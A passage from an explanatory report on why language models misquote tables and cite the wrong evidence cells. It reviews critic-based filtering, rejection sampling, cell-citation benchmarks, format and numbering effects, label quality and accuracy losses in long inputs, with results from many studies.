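Developers can also try to prevent misquotes by constraining how a model copies. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) tests one such method, CopyGen, on contracts, literature and code. On contracts, it raised Qwen3-8B's share of exact copies from 16% to 35%, and to 96% with additional training. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model, reached 56% without CopyGen. Exact copying would prevent invented values, but a model could still copy a real value from the wrong column.

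### Filtering and rejection sampling

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its responses to the same question may contain errors on some attempts but not others. Yang and colleagues relied on this variation in two methods, both of which used Sonnet 3.7 as the critic and had access to the correct answer.

Critic-based filtering works on complete responses:

1. The model answers the question eight times.
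2. The critic checks each response for data referencing errors.
3. The program keeps the responses with the fewest errors and discards the rest.
4. It picks one of the remaining responses, or takes the most common answer among them, which is majority voting.

The program keeps a group of responses because the critic doesn't check whether an answer is right. Two responses can quote the table without error and still give different answers.

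The researchers mainly report results for questions where some of the eight responses had an error and others didn't, since filtering can't help otherwise. These are the accuracies on those questions:

| Model and dataset | All responses | Filtered | Majority vote | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WikiTableQuestions | 64.59% | 70.44% | 70.84% | 73.49% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WikiTableQuestions | 57.02% | 69.89% | 64.06% | 73.11% |
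| Distill-Qwen-7B, TableBench | 55.06% | 69.62% | 67.60% | 71.65% |
| Qwen3-8B, FinQA | 54.58% | 56.48% | 56.92% | 57.54% |

Filtering alone did better than majority voting in two of these four cases and slightly worse in the other two. Combining the two methods beat majority voting alone in every case, so the critic adds information that agreement among the responses doesn't provide. Across all WikiTableQuestions questions, filtering without voting raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 77.55% to 79.65%.

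Segment-by-segment rejection sampling catches errors while the response is still being written:

1. The model writes until it reaches the next "Wait" or the end of the response.
2. The critic checks the new segment.
3. If the critic finds an error, the model discards the segment and writes it again, up to a limit of eight tries.
4. The model continues from the accepted segment until it reaches a final answer.

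This keeps an early error from affecting later steps. In the cycling example, the critic could reject the first list of 19 rows before the model relied on it. It also removes the need to write eight complete responses. The largest gain was for Distill-Qwen-7B on TableBench, from 54.77% to 66.73%. Qwen3-8B gained 1.80 points on WikiTableQuestions, reaching 78.94%.

These gains show what a very good critic could achieve, but this critic saw the correct answers, which a tool checking a new claim wouldn't have. A critic that sees the answer will examine wrong responses most closely, so filtering may favour correct responses for reasons other than accurate quotation. Yang and colleagues told the critic to ignore other kinds of error, and they print a case where it correctly attributed a wrong answer to the calculation, but that doesn't rule out this bias.

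### A critic that does not see the answer

For practical use, Yang and colleagues trained a much smaller critic, Critic-4B, from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters. It receives the table, the question and one segment, but not the correct answer. They first trained it on 2,000 of Sonnet 3.7's judgments, then on 5,712 segments, with a reward whenever its verdict matched the label.

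On 3,600 test segments, half of them flawed, Critic-4B had an F1 of 78.16%, compared with 69.51% for the same model without the training. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged segments that are flawed) and recall (the share of flawed segments that the critic flags). A critic that flagged every segment would score 66.7%, so the untrained model did only slightly better than this baseline.

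The study doesn't report precision and recall separately. If they are equal, Critic-4B misses 22 of every 100 flawed segments and wrongly flags 22 of every 100 clean ones. It could get the same F1 by missing 36 of every 100 flawed segments with no false alarms, or by missing none and wrongly flagging 56 of every 100 clean ones.

False alarms matter more in practice, because most responses are clean. Suppose Critic-4B, which had equal precision and recall on the test, checks 1,000 responses, 140 of them flawed. It would catch about 110 of the flawed responses but also flag about 190 clean ones, so nearly two thirds of its warnings would be wrong. In rejection sampling, a false alarm only means generating another response, but a person who had to review each warning would soon start ignoring them.

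The next table compares rejection sampling with the two critics. The first three columns of figures give accuracy on the full datasets, and the last shows how Critic-4B changed the DRE rate.

| Model and dataset | No critic | Sonnet 3.7 with the answer | Critic-4B | DRE rate with Critic-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WikiTableQuestions | 77.14% | 78.94% | 78.25% | 14.04% → 10.08% |
| Qwen3-8B, FinQA | 63.21% | 63.64% | 63.47% | 33.57% → 31.21% |
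| Distill-Qwen-7B, TableBench | 54.77% | 66.73% | 61.66% | 46.86% → 32.45% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WikiTableQuestions | 55.71% | 61.92% | 58.45% | 46.48% → 36.90% |

Critic-4B usually achieved at least half of the stronger critic's gain in accuracy, but most of the errors remained. For Qwen3-8B on WikiTableQuestions, the error rate after rejection sampling was still 72% of the original rate. If every new try had the same 14% chance of an error, a critic with this F1 should have brought the rate below 6%. The rate probably stayed higher because errors cluster on certain questions, where the model makes the same mistake on each try and the critic misses it each time. Yang and colleagues call the errors "largely avoidable" because a new try often removes them, but this seems less true of the errors that the critic misses.

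### Critics on unfamiliar material

A critic can do well on the kind of error it trained on and poorly on others. Yang and colleagues trained another version of the small critic on artificial errors, which they made by swapping a value for one from another row or column, deleting a row from the table, or removing a row from a list in the response. This critic did well on responses from the model or dataset used in training, but it did worse than the untrained model on FinQA and on responses by Llama 4 Scout.

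Huang and Lane (2026) found a similar pattern in *SHAM-Bench* among detectors that mark unsupported words in a text. On text that models had written from structured data, a detector trained on the same collection scored an F1 of 0.654, while GPT-5-mini, given only a prompt, scored 0.528. Another detector trained on that collection scored 0.614 there but only 0.198 on biographies, where GPT-5-mini scored 0.525. These figures aren't comparable with Critic-4B's 78.16%, because only about 4% of the words in the texts written from data were unsupported, which makes a high F1 much harder to reach.

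General-purpose critics can also fail to check the table at all. Zou and colleagues took 500 responses in which a model had retrieved part of a table, and replaced that part with a random part of the same table. A 72-billion-parameter critic designed to score steps in mathematical reasoning gave both versions nearly the same scores. Its scores improved when the researchers put the retrieved table content immediately before the step it was judging. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter critic that can run code to look up values. It selected better responses than the much larger critic, so access to the table seems to matter more than size for this task.

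### Frontier models in 2026

There seem to be no published DRE rates for the frontier models of 2026, but other tests cover parts of the problem. Misquotes have become rare when a model only has to copy values from a table in clean text. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes a test in which six open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and Gemma 4, extracted results from ten papers. Excluding one dataset with inconsistent units, two models' values differed by more than rounding in only 30 of 16,298 comparisons. Agreement doesn't prove that both values are right, but the researchers also checked one table by hand and found every extracted number in the paper.

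Omissions were more common. Three of the six models left out the same nine of the 26 methods in that table, apparently treating these variants of other methods as side experiments. This is a different failure from losing one's place in a list, and a careful reader might make the same choice. A critic model would need a definition of what the list should include before it could flag these omissions as errors.

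Images of tables are much harder to read. *WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on screenshots, scans and photographs from the web. When asked only for the contents of a range of cells, Gemini 3 Pro was right 66.7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 46.7% and GPT-5.2 43.3%. Poor image quality can cause a model to misread a single digit. In an example from *TableVista* (2026), GPT-5.4 read 11.8 correctly in a clean image but as 15.8 in a simulated photograph, possibly because 15.2 was nearby.

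Newer models make similar mistakes. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol, on questions about scanned US Treasury records. Misread digits were the most common cause of failure, at 36% of 1,269 failed attempts. They affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones. In one task the correct figure was $6,679,298,407.45, but 16 of 30 attempts gave $6,679,296,407.45, with the faint 8 read as a 6. The agents relied largely on a separate document reader to turn the scans into text, so that tool may have caused some of these errors.

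Trying again often doesn't fix such errors. Each agent attempted each of the 70 tasks three times, and in 72 of the 700 agent-task pairs it gave the same wrong number every time. A critic may also miss them. When Tambi and colleagues used a language model as the grader, it passed 32 wrong answers even though it had the answer key. Most of those answers were off by one digit. They instead graded the benchmark with a short Python program that checks whether the number falls within a narrow range around the correct value.

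## Correct verdicts with the wrong evidence cells

If a model links the running claim to the Dev accuracy scores, which also differ by 4.2, it gives the right verdict but cites the wrong cells. When researchers score verdicts and cells separately, models score far higher on verdicts than on cells.

### How a verdict can be right without the right cells

One reason a model can give the correct verdict but cite the wrong cells is luck. There are only two possible verdicts, so a random guess has a 1 in 2 chance of being correct, while a random pair from the eight scores in the running table has a 1 in 28 chance of being the right pair.

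A model can also reach the right verdict from partial cues. If the claim were only that our model beats the baseline on test F1, any of the four columns would give the right verdict, because Ours has the higher score in all of them. A model might also spot some false claims by their wording. In SciTab, the dataset of claims about scientific tables, the true claims come from published papers, but a language model wrote the false ones and people then checked them. *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that claims altered in this way often contain giveaways, such as an added "not".

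A third possibility is that the model relies on prior knowledge. Many test tables come from Wikipedia or published papers, which were probably in the model's training data. A model that has memorized a paper's conclusion can judge a claim about that conclusion without using the table.

It's also possible that the model read the right cells but cited the wrong ones. The link is just as wrong for the reader, but improving how the model reads tables wouldn't fix it, because the mistake is in how the model reports the cells it used.

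Answer correctness and citation quality can also vary separately in ordinary text. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions about long documents and cite numbered chunks of 1 to 32 sentences. Using the best chunk size for each model instead of a very small one improved citation quality by 18% to 59%, but changed answer correctness by only −2.3% to +4.4%. In one example, the model answered correctly but cited only the sentence that named the person, Alberic III, and not the ones that gave the relationship in question, the equivalent of a false-negative link in a table.

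### Verdicts and cells on the same claims

Ho and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Table-Text Alignment*. They took 372 SciTab claims, 195 true and 177 false, and marked the smallest set of cells needed to judge each one. The models had to give a verdict and list the necessary cells by row and column number. The table shows macro-F1 scores out of 100. "Direct" means a prompt without worked examples, and "step by step" means a prompt with four examples that asks the model to reason first.

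| Model | Verdict, direct | Cells, direct | Verdict, step by step | Cells, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 32.4 | 88.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.5 | 32.8 | 81.5 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.2 | 31.8 | 73.9 | 36.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.3 | 20.7 | 67.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 23.6 | 62.4 | 22.6 |

GPT-4o scored highest on verdicts, but Qwen 2.5 72B scored highest on cell selection, with 50.8. The researchers ran GPT-4o on only 100 claims to save money, so its lead over Qwen on verdicts could be due to chance. However, the 56-point gap between GPT-4o's verdict and cell selection scores is too large to be due to chance.

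With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 88 of the 100 claims, but the cells it selected did not exactly match the annotators' for any of them. Exact matching is a strict standard, so Ho and colleagues also used a looser one that counted a selection as correct if its F1 was at least 50. By that standard, GPT-4o got both the verdict and the cells right for 30 claims and only the verdict right for 58.

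If the models based their verdicts on the cells they named, correct verdicts should come with better cell selections than wrong verdicts do. This can be checked with the figures below, which are calculated from the published counts and show the share of selections with an F1 of at least 50.

| Model | When the verdict was right | When the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57% | 40% |
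| Llama 3.1 70B | 35% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 15% |

Only Qwen 2.5 72B clearly shows the expected pattern. GPT-4o's 58% is based on only 12 claims, so it is weak evidence of a reversal. But for four of the five models, a correct verdict was little or no indication that the evidence cells were correct.

Ho and colleagues also gave the open models the annotators' evidence cells along with the table. Llama 3.1 8B's verdict score rose from 53.2 to 63.0, but Qwen 2.5 72B's fell slightly, from 83.5 to 81.9. The researchers suggest that correct verdicts do not come from faithful reasoning. That may be true, but a model that already used the right cells and couldn't name them would also gain nothing from being given them.

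### Finding the cells when the answer is known

ViTaB-A removes the verdict from the task, since the models receive the correct answer and only have to name the supporting cells, in spreadsheet style (such as E7). Alqurnawi and colleagues used 200 tables in each of three formats, all from HiTab, and added row and column labels to every table. In a separate test the models had to answer the questions themselves. These are averages over four models with about 4 billion parameters and three ways of prompting:

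| Format | Correct answers | Correct cells | Correct rows | Correct columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 48.66% | 33.89% | 61.04% | 44.20% |
| Markdown | 55.08% | 25.55% | 71.63% | 30.03% |
| JSON | 55.16% | 0.88% | 5.93% | 26.15% |

Models answered questions least accurately when tables were given as images, but they selected evidence cells most accurately in that format. A developer who chose a format by its question-answering score would therefore choose a poor one for linking claims to cells. The models' confidence also did not reliably indicate whether they had selected the right cells.

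In Markdown, the models found the right row more than twice as often as the right column. Alqurnawi and colleagues suggest that this is because a row usually stands for something concrete, such as a person or a product, while a column stands for an abstract attribute. In the running example, the row Ours is easy to pick out from the claim, but "F1" matches two columns. *Table-GPT* (2023) had already reported difficulty with columns. When GPT-3 was given a value that appeared only once in a table and asked for its column header, it was right for 46% of 1,000 real tables.

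Some of the ViTaB-A figures look inconsistent. InternVL3.5, prompted with a worked example, found 52.6% of cells in images but only 16.43% of columns. A correct cell is always in a correct column, so the two measures can't use the same scoring rule. The overall pattern doesn't depend on this model. Without it, the averages for correct cells are about 27% for images, 21% for Markdown and 0.8% for JSON.

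Larger models did much better, except on JSON. With step-by-step prompting, Qwen3-VL-32B found 70.1% of cells in images and 59.0% in Markdown, but only 1.0% in JSON. No model scored above about 1.5% on JSON.

### Poor grounding or wrong coordinates?

The JSON score could mean that the models didn't know which cells supported the answer, which would be poor grounding, or that they knew the cells but couldn't give their coordinates, such as E7.

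Several details favour the second explanation. The models answered questions about JSON tables as well as questions about Markdown tables, so they could read the format. They also found columns almost as often, 26% of the time in JSON and 30% in Markdown. But they found rows only 6% of the time in JSON, compared with 72% in Markdown. If they had found rows equally often in both formats, and row and column errors were independent, they would have got about 19% of the cells right in JSON and 22% in Markdown. Larger models also did no better than smaller ones on JSON, although they did much better in the other formats, and one would expect a larger model to be better at grounding in any format.

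A numbering problem would produce this pattern. JSON tables are often lists of records that repeat the column names in each record instead of using a header row. If a model calls the first record row 1, but the answer key counts two header rows and calls it row 3, the model will get every row number wrong. The added labels should have prevented this, but only if the models used them.

Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TABVERSE*, show that coordinates can fail in this way even for a much stronger model. They gave GPT-5.2 the same tables in several formats, though not in JSON, and tested several skills:

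| Format | Answers a question | Names the column at a given position | Gives the value at a given position | Gives the position of a value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML text | 57.4% | 94.8% | 86.0% | 53.3% |
| Markdown text | 58.0% | 96.2% | 34.8% | 14.8% |
| LaTeX text | 57.3% | 97.6% | 17.2% | 7.0% |
| Images (average) | 55.1% | 94.9% | 18.6% | 3.1% |

Accuracy in answering questions hardly changed with the format, but accuracy in giving a value's position fell from 53.3% to about 3%. The researchers trace many of the errors to the header. Their answer key starts counting at the first row of data, but models often count the header as row 0, which shifts every row number by one. On images, GPT-5.2 got about 45% of the individual row and column numbers right but only 3% of the pairs, which would be expected if it usually got the column right and the row wrong. Repeated values caused further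 errors, because the model could give the position of a different copy.

When Ahsan and colleagues removed the prompt's instructions about headers and numbering, GPT-5.2's score for giving the value at a specified position in an image of a table rose by 52.7 points. The model's ability to read the table can't have changed that much, so the score must depend heavily on whether the model's numbering matches the answer key's.

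Markdown may also make positions easier to track. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes features inside a language model that become active on the separators in Markdown tables and indicate the row or column number. JSON has no grid of separators. But the evidence comes from a small set of artificial tables and doesn't show that models use these features when they report a cell.

Faulty conversion is a less likely cause. Ho, Wu and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to convert tables to JSON for their own dataset and found that 19 of 100 did not match the originals. Errors on that scale would probably have lowered ViTaB-A's question-answering score for JSON as well.

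The JSON figure is therefore better evidence of a numbering problem than of poor grounding. A direct test would be to have models identify a cell by its row name and header path instead of by a cell ID such as E7. Numbering explains much less of the Markdown result, where the models found most of the rows but usually chose the wrong column.

Fixing the format of a model's cell citations can also reveal that the cited cells don't support its reasoning. *RSAT* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) studied six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When the models answered a question first and added cell coordinates afterward, only 12.7% of their outputs were in a valid format, so their citation scores mostly measured formatting. After training on about 1,000 worked examples, almost all the outputs were valid and about 99% of the cited cells existed, but the average score for how well those cells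 supported the reasoning was only 0.224 out of 1. Further training that rewarded this score raised it to 0.826.

Another language model computes that score from the values of the cited cells, without their headers. It may therefore score correct citations too low, since a cell that contains only "15" doesn't show that a team had 15 wins. The same model supplied the reward during training, so part of the improvement may come from learning what it scores highly.

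### Changing the table to test the verdict

Researchers can also test whether a verdict depends on the right cells without asking the model to name them. For SciClaimEval, as in the NTCIR-19 competition, annotators edited the table so that a true claim became false, usually by changing values or swapping the names of rows or columns. The claim's wording stays the same, so the model can't tell the true and false versions apart from the wording alone.

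Ho, Wu and colleagues score the results by pair accuracy, the share of claims that the model judges correctly against both the original and the altered table. Random guessing gives 25%. If the baseline's test F1 in the running example changed from 78.0 to 79.0, a model that relied on the Dev accuracy scores would still call the claim true and get no credit for the pair.

The strongest of the 11 models tested was o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. On the test set's tables, shown as images, it had a macro-F1 of 81.7 but a pair accuracy of 65.6%, a gap of 16 points. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, had a macro-F1 of 74.6 and a pair accuracy of 52.0%, a gap of almost 23 points. Two people who judged 45 of the dataset's table samples had an average macro-F1 of 87.9, but there is no human pair accuracy.

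The researchers take such gaps between F1 and pair accuracy as a sign of guessing or superficial cues, but the gap alone is weak evidence of this. A model must judge both tables in a pair correctly, so its pair accuracy would be lower than its F1 even if its errors were unrelated. On the samples that form pairs, o4-mini's macro-F1 was 82.3. If its accuracy on single tables is about the same, unrelated errors would give a pair accuracy of 0.823² ≈ 68%, close to the 65.6% it achieved.

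Together, the two scores show how often a model's verdict stays the same when the annotator's edit reverses the truth of the claim. The correct verdicts in a pair are opposites, so a model that gets exactly one of them right has given the same verdict twice. If *a* is the accuracy on single tables and *b* is the pair accuracy, the share of pairs with an unchanged verdict is 2(*a* − *b*). For o4-mini this is about 33%. Some of these cases might be due to misreading the image, and others to relying on other cells.

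Pair accuracy can detect when a model gives the same verdict to both versions in a pair. In an extreme case, one of the older LLaVA models had a macro-F1 of 48.4 on the whole test set, which also includes figures. That is about what guessing would give, but its pair accuracy was 1.8%, far below the 25% for guessing. It must have given both versions the same verdict in more than nine pairs out of ten.

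A correct pair shows that the verdict responded to the edit, but not that the model could name the edited cells. A tool that displays links would still need a separate test of its cell selection.

### Could the reference labels be at fault?

All the cell scores assume that the annotators' cells are the only correct evidence, but a claim can have several valid sets of evidence. For example, the claim that our model scores above 85 on every measure in the running table is false, and any one of 83.5, 82.2 and 84.9 is enough to refute it. If the annotator marked 83.5 and the model checking the claim chose 82.2, that model would score zero for a valid answer.

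Agreement between human annotators gives a rough idea of how much ambiguity and labeling mistakes lower models' scores. In *Table-Text Alignment*, the second annotator had a macro-F1 of 78.0 against the first, 22 points short of perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 32.4, about 68 points short, so ambiguity and labeling mistakes might account for a third of its shortfall. For Qwen 2.5 72B's best score, the share would be about 45%. These shares could be too low if models choose valid alternatives that people rarely think of. Still, GPT-4o scored 46 points below the second annotator, and Qwen scored 27 points below.

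Some older, widely used datasets have worse labels. Anvekar and colleagues found error rates of 21.7% in ToTTo, which pairs Wikipedia tables with descriptive sentences, and 55.3% in FetaQA, which has questions with sentence-length answers. One FetaQA question is which films Pooja Ramachandran played Cathy in. The answer names two films and adds that one is the Telugu version of the other. Five cells are enough to support this: the two titles, the two roles and the word "Telugu". The original labels mark nine cells, including three years and the title of an unrelated film.

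A system that chose exactly those five cells would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 5/9, for an F1 of 0.71. If every faulty label were like this one, a perfect system would lose about 16 points on FetaQA and 6 on ToTTo. If it got no credit for the faulty examples, it would lose about 55 points on FetaQA and 22 on ToTTo. Labels this poor could change the ranking of two similar systems. But *Table-Text Alignment* has its own labels and ViTaB-A uses HiTab's, so these error rates don't apply directly to either.

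To get more reliable labels, Anvekar and colleagues built CiteBench, which has about 1,500 examples from ToTTo, FetaQA and AITQA, a set of questions about airlines' annual reports. Annotators linked each phrase of an answer to the cells that support it. On 250 examples, they agreed well but not completely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72. Cells still seem easier to label than reasoning steps. Kwok and colleagues compared a language model's judgments with people's and found a kappa of 0.68 for cells but only 0.48 for whether a reasoning step was correct, even after leaving out the steps that people were unsure about.

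Simple prompting performed poorly on CiteBench's FetaQA examples even with corrected labels. GPT-4o with a few worked examples had a cell precision of 27.4% and a recall of 17.8%. TraceBack, using the same model, reached 89.8% precision and 78.8% recall. Most of the labelled cells can therefore be found, so most of the simple prompt's errors must come from the prompting method rather than the labels.

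Mistakes in the labels explain even less of the differences between formats in ViTaB-A, because images, Markdown and JSON share the same reference cells. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 70.1% on images, which suggests that such mistakes can account for at most about 30 points of any model's shortfall. The 4-billion-parameter models fell 74 points short of a perfect score on Markdown and 99 points short on JSON.

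## Why long inputs raise the error rate

Models make more errors when they have more text to search. TableTale linked mentions less accurately in larger tables, and accuracy keeps falling in far longer inputs. As an input grows, more cells resemble the right one, the cells a claim needs lie further apart, and the added length can itself cause errors, even if the extra text is blank. Long tables usually involve all three problems, so researchers have to vary one at a time to separate their effects.

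### How far accuracy falls

Researchers measure length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Tables in scientific papers are usually short. *RUST-BENCH* (Abhyankar, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 255 tokens for tables in SciTab. Its own tables, which cover research grants and basketball games, average about 23,000 tokens, mostly because the rows contain long passages of text.

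Abhyankar and colleagues grouped these tables by length, from 10,000 to 85,000 tokens. The accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B fell steadily as the tables got longer, most sharply past 35,000 to 50,000 tokens, even though all the tables fit within the models' input limits. But the groups contained different tables rather than longer and shorter versions of the same ones, so the longer tables may also have had harder questions. The models did about equally well on the grant tables, which average 32,000 tokens, and the basketball tables, which average 18,000. Either the grant questions are easier, or length matters little below 35,000 tokens.

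Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Same Content, Different Representations*, compared tables of under 100 rows with longer ones. They presented each table in two forms, one with ordinary columns and one with some columns rewritten as sentences. These accuracies average the two:

| Method | Under 100 rows | 100 rows or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the table | 53.3% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the table | 67.1% | 14.9% |
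| Qwen3-235B reads the table | 46.7% | 24.2% |
| A model writes a database query | 63.9% | 52.0% |

The content was the same in both forms, but the short and long tables had different questions. The last row gives a rough idea of how much this difference affected accuracy. With that method, the model receives only the column names and a few example values, then writes a query that a program runs on the table. Table length should have little effect, yet accuracy still fell by 12 points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 25 points, so perhaps half of its drop came from harder questions.

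On ordinary tables, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 60.8% on simple lookups and from 76.6% to 41.3% on questions with several steps, so the mix of question types doesn't explain the drop. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell as tables got wider, from 52.8% with up to five columns to 37.8% with 6 to 20 and 27.9% with more than 20, though only 89 questions concerned the widest tables.

A much larger study used documents instead of tables. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran 35 open-weight models on a total of 172 billion tokens. A program generated the documents from a database, so every question had a known answer. Of the 35 models, 26 took the test at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and their median drop was 10.4 points. The table shows some of them, each at its best setting:

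| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.5% | 90.5% | best at 128,000 |
| GLM 4.5 | 97.4% | 87.4% | best at 32,000 |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | smallest drop |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 38.4% | largest drop |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 32.8% | 21.1% | worst at 128,000 |

Only Llama 3.2 1B improved, and it scored below 30% at both lengths. At 128,000 tokens, the best and worst models were 69 points apart, so the choice of model mattered much more than the length. Llama 3.1 405B scored 58.3% at 128,000 tokens, well below the 79.4% that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored at 32,000.

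The decline can be abrupt. GLM 4.6 scored 85.8% at 128,000 tokens and 37.7% at 200,000, a length it officially supports. Roig also asked questions about things that appear nowhere in the documents, and GLM 4.6 invented answers to 7% of them at 32,000 tokens and 72% at 200,000. The equivalent error in linking would be a hallucinated link.

### More similar cells

Every extra cell that looks like the right one is another chance to pick the wrong one. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, describe this mathematically. Each item in the input has a score for how well it matches the question, and higher scores attract more of the model's attention. The right item's score has a fixed ceiling. The scores of the N wrong items vary at random, so the highest of them tends to rise as N grows. If *q* is the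 chance that any one wrong item scores too low to interfere, and *a* is the accuracy the model would have without using the evidence, then

accuracy ≤ *a* + (1 − *a*) × *q*ᴺ

Suppose *q* is 99.9% and *a* is zero. Accuracy can then be at most 96% with 40 wrong cells and 37% with 1,000. To keep the limit at 96% with 1,000, the right cell's score would have to rise from about 3.1 to 3.9 standard deviations above the average wrong cell's. That is a fairly small increase for 25 times as many cells, so a model slightly better at telling cells apart can handle a much larger table.

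The formula assumes that the scores are independent, which is unrealistic for tables because a model that confuses Dev with Test will probably do so in every row. N counts only the items that could plausibly be mistaken for the right one, so a long input full of unrelated text might add few errors.

Ghaffari and colleagues tested this by keeping the length fixed. Each input had 300 records and about 20,000 tokens, and exactly one record held the answer. Only the other records changed:

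| The other records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 100% | 100% |
| Same subject, different attribute | 100% | 100% |
| Same format, different entity | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Entity with the same surname | 100% | 98.3% |

A table most resembles the third case because its rows all have the same format. In that case, only Claude's drop was statistically significant, and its true size could be anywhere from 3 to 22 points. Shared surnames did less harm than one might expect, possibly because the first names distinguished the records.

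*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) kept the length and the task fixed and found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse when the input contained more wrong items similar to the right one. *MMTU* (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4o can find a single planted fact in a long document every time but still struggle to find a single cell in a large table. The cell may be harder to find because its neighbors are usually of the same kind, unlike the text around a planted fact.

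Irrelevant text can do harm even when it is short. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), it lowered a model's score for the right answer, but the effect leveled off at about 50 tokens. The content of the text mattered more than its position. The longest passages had only 300 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether thousands of tokens would do further harm.

### Evidence in several places

Errors compound when a claim depends on several cells, so a small drop in accuracy on each cell becomes a large drop for the whole claim. Suppose a model finds a given cell 98% of the time in a short table and 90% of the time in a long one. A claim that one system is the best of ten depends on ten scores. If the errors are independent, the model's chance of finding all ten is 82% in the short table and 35% in the long one.

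BABILong, one of the tests used in *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026), hides short statements about people and objects in the text of novels. Claude Opus 4.7 answered questions that depend on one statement almost perfectly, both with no added text and in inputs of 32,000 tokens. On questions that depend on two statements, its accuracy fell from 90% with no added text to between 35% and 40% at 32,000 tokens. The added text was of the same kind and length for both types of question, so length alone can't explain the difference.

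The gap is large, although each length had only 20 questions of each kind. But the distance between the statements may not be the cause. When Arjmandi cut the 32,000-token inputs to a quarter of their length and kept every statement, accuracy on the two-statement questions did not recover. Either 8,000 tokens are already enough to lower accuracy, or something else made those questions hard.

Roig's results show a similar pattern over longer inputs. As the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's score fell from 92.9% to 81.7% on questions about one document, but from 93.1% to 60.7% on questions that combine several. The scores were nearly equal at 32,000 tokens, so the questions that combine documents were not simply harder to begin with. However, a longer input also has more documents to combine, so the number of facts increased along with how widely they were spread.

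### Length itself

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove both of the other effects. They kept all the evidence together at the start of the input, put the question at the end, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. In one task, which resembled reading a table, the model received the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them. The other tasks were math problems, multiple-choice questions and programming.

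The researchers first used essays as filler and checked separately whether the models could recite the evidence word for word. With 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited it perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, yet its accuracy on those questions fell by 24.2%. Perfect recitation doesn't quite prove that the model found the right evidence when answering, since a model that can recite all 50 values might still pick the wrong three to add.

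Replacing the essays with blank space removes nearly all the distraction. Accuracy usually fell less than it did with the essays, but with 30,000 blank tokens both small models still lost at least 7 points on every task, and Llama lost 48 points on the addition task.

Finally, Du and colleagues masked the filler, so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. The input was then the same as the short version except that the two parts were 30,000 positions apart. Accuracy still fell:

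| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 values | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| Math problems | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

This is the strongest evidence that length alone hurts performance, since no other content remained that the model could mistake for the information it needed. Du and colleagues link the drop to training, which may bias models toward some positions in the input.

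Distance between the evidence and the question can't be the only cause. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points when the blank space came before the evidence and the question came immediately after it. A likely reason is that thousands of blank tokens each take a little attention, which leaves less for the evidence.

### Whether newer models have the problem

Larger models were less affected, even in 2025. With 30,000 blank tokens in the input, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every addition problem right. On the other tasks, GPT-4o lost between 1 and 7 points, while Gemini lost up to 4 on two of them and gained 6 on the math problems.

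Arjmandi tested newer models in August 2026 by removing only irrelevant text. If such text still does harm, accuracy should rise when it goes. These are the BABILong scores:

| Model | Full input | A quarter of the length, all statements kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% |

The two smaller models improved and the two larger ones barely changed. Arjmandi says this is because the larger models were already near their maximum. That is true of GPT-5.5 but not really of Opus, at 72.5%. The typical BABILong input was also only about 7,000 tokens long.

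His second main test, GraphWalks, is more relevant to long tables because its inputs are lists of connections between points, much like a two-column table, and are typically about 68,000 tokens long. Removing irrelevant connections did not significantly change the performance of any of the four models, though the test used only 50 questions.

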